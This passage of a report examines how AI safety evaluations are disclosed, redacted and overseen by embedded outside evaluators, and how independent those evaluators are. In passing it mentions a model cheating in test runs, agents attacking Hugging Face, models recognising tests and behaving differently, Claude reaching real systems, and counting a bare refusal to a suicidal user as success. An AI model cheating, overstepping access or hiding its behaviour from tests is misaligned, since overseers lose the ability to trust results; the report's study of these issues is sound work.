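| Serving stack | The exact model version, but no question about the engine or hardware |
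| Grader | Who or what graded the answers, how, and any comparison with other graders |
| Excluded runs | The number of runs, but no question about which ones the evaluator left out |
| Uncertainty | A measure of uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions |
| Decision rule | Results that would show or rule out a dangerous ability, and what would disprove the conclusion |

Omitting information about excluded runs could matter a lot. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. A developer could accurately describe the test, the grader and the number of runs, and still treat such runs in whichever way gave the most convenient figure.

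STREAM is strongest on the decision rule, which was missing from OpenAI's account of o3's biology results. It also covers notable disagreements about the results and how long staff had to interpret them before release. But McCaslin and colleagues stress that it measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test. A developer could answer every STREAM question about a refusal benchmark and still wrongly conclude that its chatbot is safe for users in crisis.

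A disclosure by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, gives some idea of how AEF-1 works in practice. The standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five for GPT-6 Astra but got four. It therefore reduced the scope of its work. Because of AEF-1, readers learned that the assessment was rushed, but SecureBio did not get more time.

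The NeurIPS proposal goes further by limiting what researchers may conclude from evidence they can't share. If publication is safe, they release the prompts, code and grading rules. If it would be dangerous, they show the materials to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If neither is possible, they may mention the result as background but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold. This rule gives researchers a reason to share as much as they can. However, a conference cannot stop companies from making stronger claims in the system cards they publish on their own websites.

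### Reasons to keep some details secret

Full publication could cause harm. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain hard questions with correct answers, and its transcripts may include useful advice. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous for similar reasons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out such details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

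Commercial secrets are harder to handle, because the information that rivals want may also be what a reader needs to judge the risk. Suppose a developer's models have started to improve faster. The computing power used in each training run would help show whether AI researchers caused the change or the developer trained larger models, but it would also show competitors how the developer spends its money. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it will not publish.

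Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. An evaluator can release a few examples and keep the rest private, but readers have to trust that the examples are typical. An outside checker could reduce this problem without publishing the questions. If the checker regraded 60 randomly chosen transcripts and found no mistakes, readers could be 95% confident that the grader's error rate was below about 5% (3/60), though they would still have to trust the checker's grading.

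Some secrecy seems justified. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public safety redaction. It concluded that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, although it had a reservation about some of the information in one passage.

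Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its October assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress. The redactions affected the assessment's central question. Readers learned that METR thought the pace had roughly doubled, but they could not weigh the strongest evidence.

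Outsiders may be unable to repeat a test even with an unredacted report, because they may not have the same model or harness and because web pages change. For one evaluation, Anthropic used a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents that people had checked, so that later runs could search the same material. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite this as evidence that developers can make tests reproducible when they choose to.

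### Giving outsiders deep access

As an alternative to full publication, Anthropic lets outsiders see confidential evidence and publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that this access excluded customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

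Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, provided it doesn't reveal the hidden information. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
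| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Employee-like access, so far for METR | Similar to the second level |

Anthropic's announcement originally placed SecureBio at the first level. The company later deleted that statement, according to a correction in Soni's *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*.

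These terms followed a dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people told Reuters, for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

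OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. But a company can influence a report without changing its conclusions. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays Reuters' reporting, OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main findings had not changed.

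In November, OpenAI announced its own programme, with embedded assessors from four organisations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", but the terms are narrower. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

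OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its restrictions still make it harder to find problems that nobody has thought to ask about. An assessor can request a document only after learning it exists, often from a chance remark by a colleague. An employee with a concern may keep quiet if management will hear about the conversation.

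### How independent are the evaluators?

When evaluators have deep access, readers rely less on trust in developers and more on trust in evaluators. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report relied partly on internal documents. METR (2025) had also asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions that METR expected to be important to the argument, but could not publish the answers when the review came out. For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR gave each participating company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. Readers can examine METR's published reasoning in both cases, but not all the facts it used.

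METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it does use the companies' models for free. NPR quotes METR's admission that this free access and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with them. However, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier to turn down poor terms. It has also publicly questioned Anthropic's wording, including "less than two" in the August report.

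Doubts about an evaluator's independence can make its endorsement much less informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer's safety claim is wrong. If a careful evaluator endorses 90% of correct claims and 10% of wrong ones, its endorsement lowers that chance to 2.7% (0.02/0.74). But if there is a 25% chance that the evaluator would endorse anything to keep its access, the endorsement lowers the chance of an error only to about 8% (0.065/0.805).

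Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced, while another part of Accenture works with Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its models. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money.

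Financial auditing gives some reason for concern about assessors who depend on the companies they assess. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that the auditor Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. It also cites research showing that financial dependence biases auditors' findings towards what management wants. An assessor may also have a conflict of interest from owning shares in the company or hoping to work there later.

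Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors have legal powers and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them, whereas METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission. Outside testing of models is also optional. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Ruberry's (2026) *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

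More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent assessments, broad access and protection for assessors against retaliation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. A law could stop developers from choosing only agreeable evaluators or allowing just four days for an evaluation. It would not by itself increase the number of qualified evaluators, and many experts have worked with or for the developers.

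Developers also have a legitimate worry about giving outsiders access, because each one is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public systems. It believes they obtained no sensitive information.

### Which faults readers could find

Some faults would be easy to find in a complete report, while others would remain even if a developer published every transcript.

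| Fault | What the developer or evaluator would disclose | Could a reader find it? |
|---|---|---|
| A budget that is too small | Scores at increasing budgets | Usually, if the score is still rising at the limit |
| A weak harness | Code, prompts and tools | Sometimes, though showing the size of the error requires a better harness |
| Grading errors | Transcripts and grades | Yes, by regrading a sample |
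| Selective exclusion of runs | Every run, with reasons for leaving any out | Yes, if the records are complete |
| Serving faults | Settings, software versions and raw replies | Sometimes, since a shortened reply is easier to see than a lost setting |
| A poor measure of safety | Test questions, replies and the argument for the claim | Often, for example if a bare refusal to a suicidal user counts as a success |
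| Awareness of being tested | Transcripts, including written reasoning | Only if the model leaves signs of it |
| A fault that no test triggers | The range of situations tested | No, though a reader might notice an untested situation |

The records a report relies on may be wrong. In the tests where Claude reached real systems, a report based on the evaluators' instructions would have repeated their mistake about the network. Even publishing the transcripts might not have exposed the mistake quickly, since Anthropic had them for months without noticing it.

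Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. An accurate report of the official results would not have exposed the fraud, which researchers found by measuring emissions on the road. The closest equivalent for AI is to compare test results with records of how a model behaves in ordinary use. Outsiders could do this only if developers gave them those records, which may contain customers' private data.

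For hidden faults in a model, the most useful figure to disclose would be the detection rate of the developer's audit. Even if a rule required it, developers could not report this rate until someone had measured it in blind trials.
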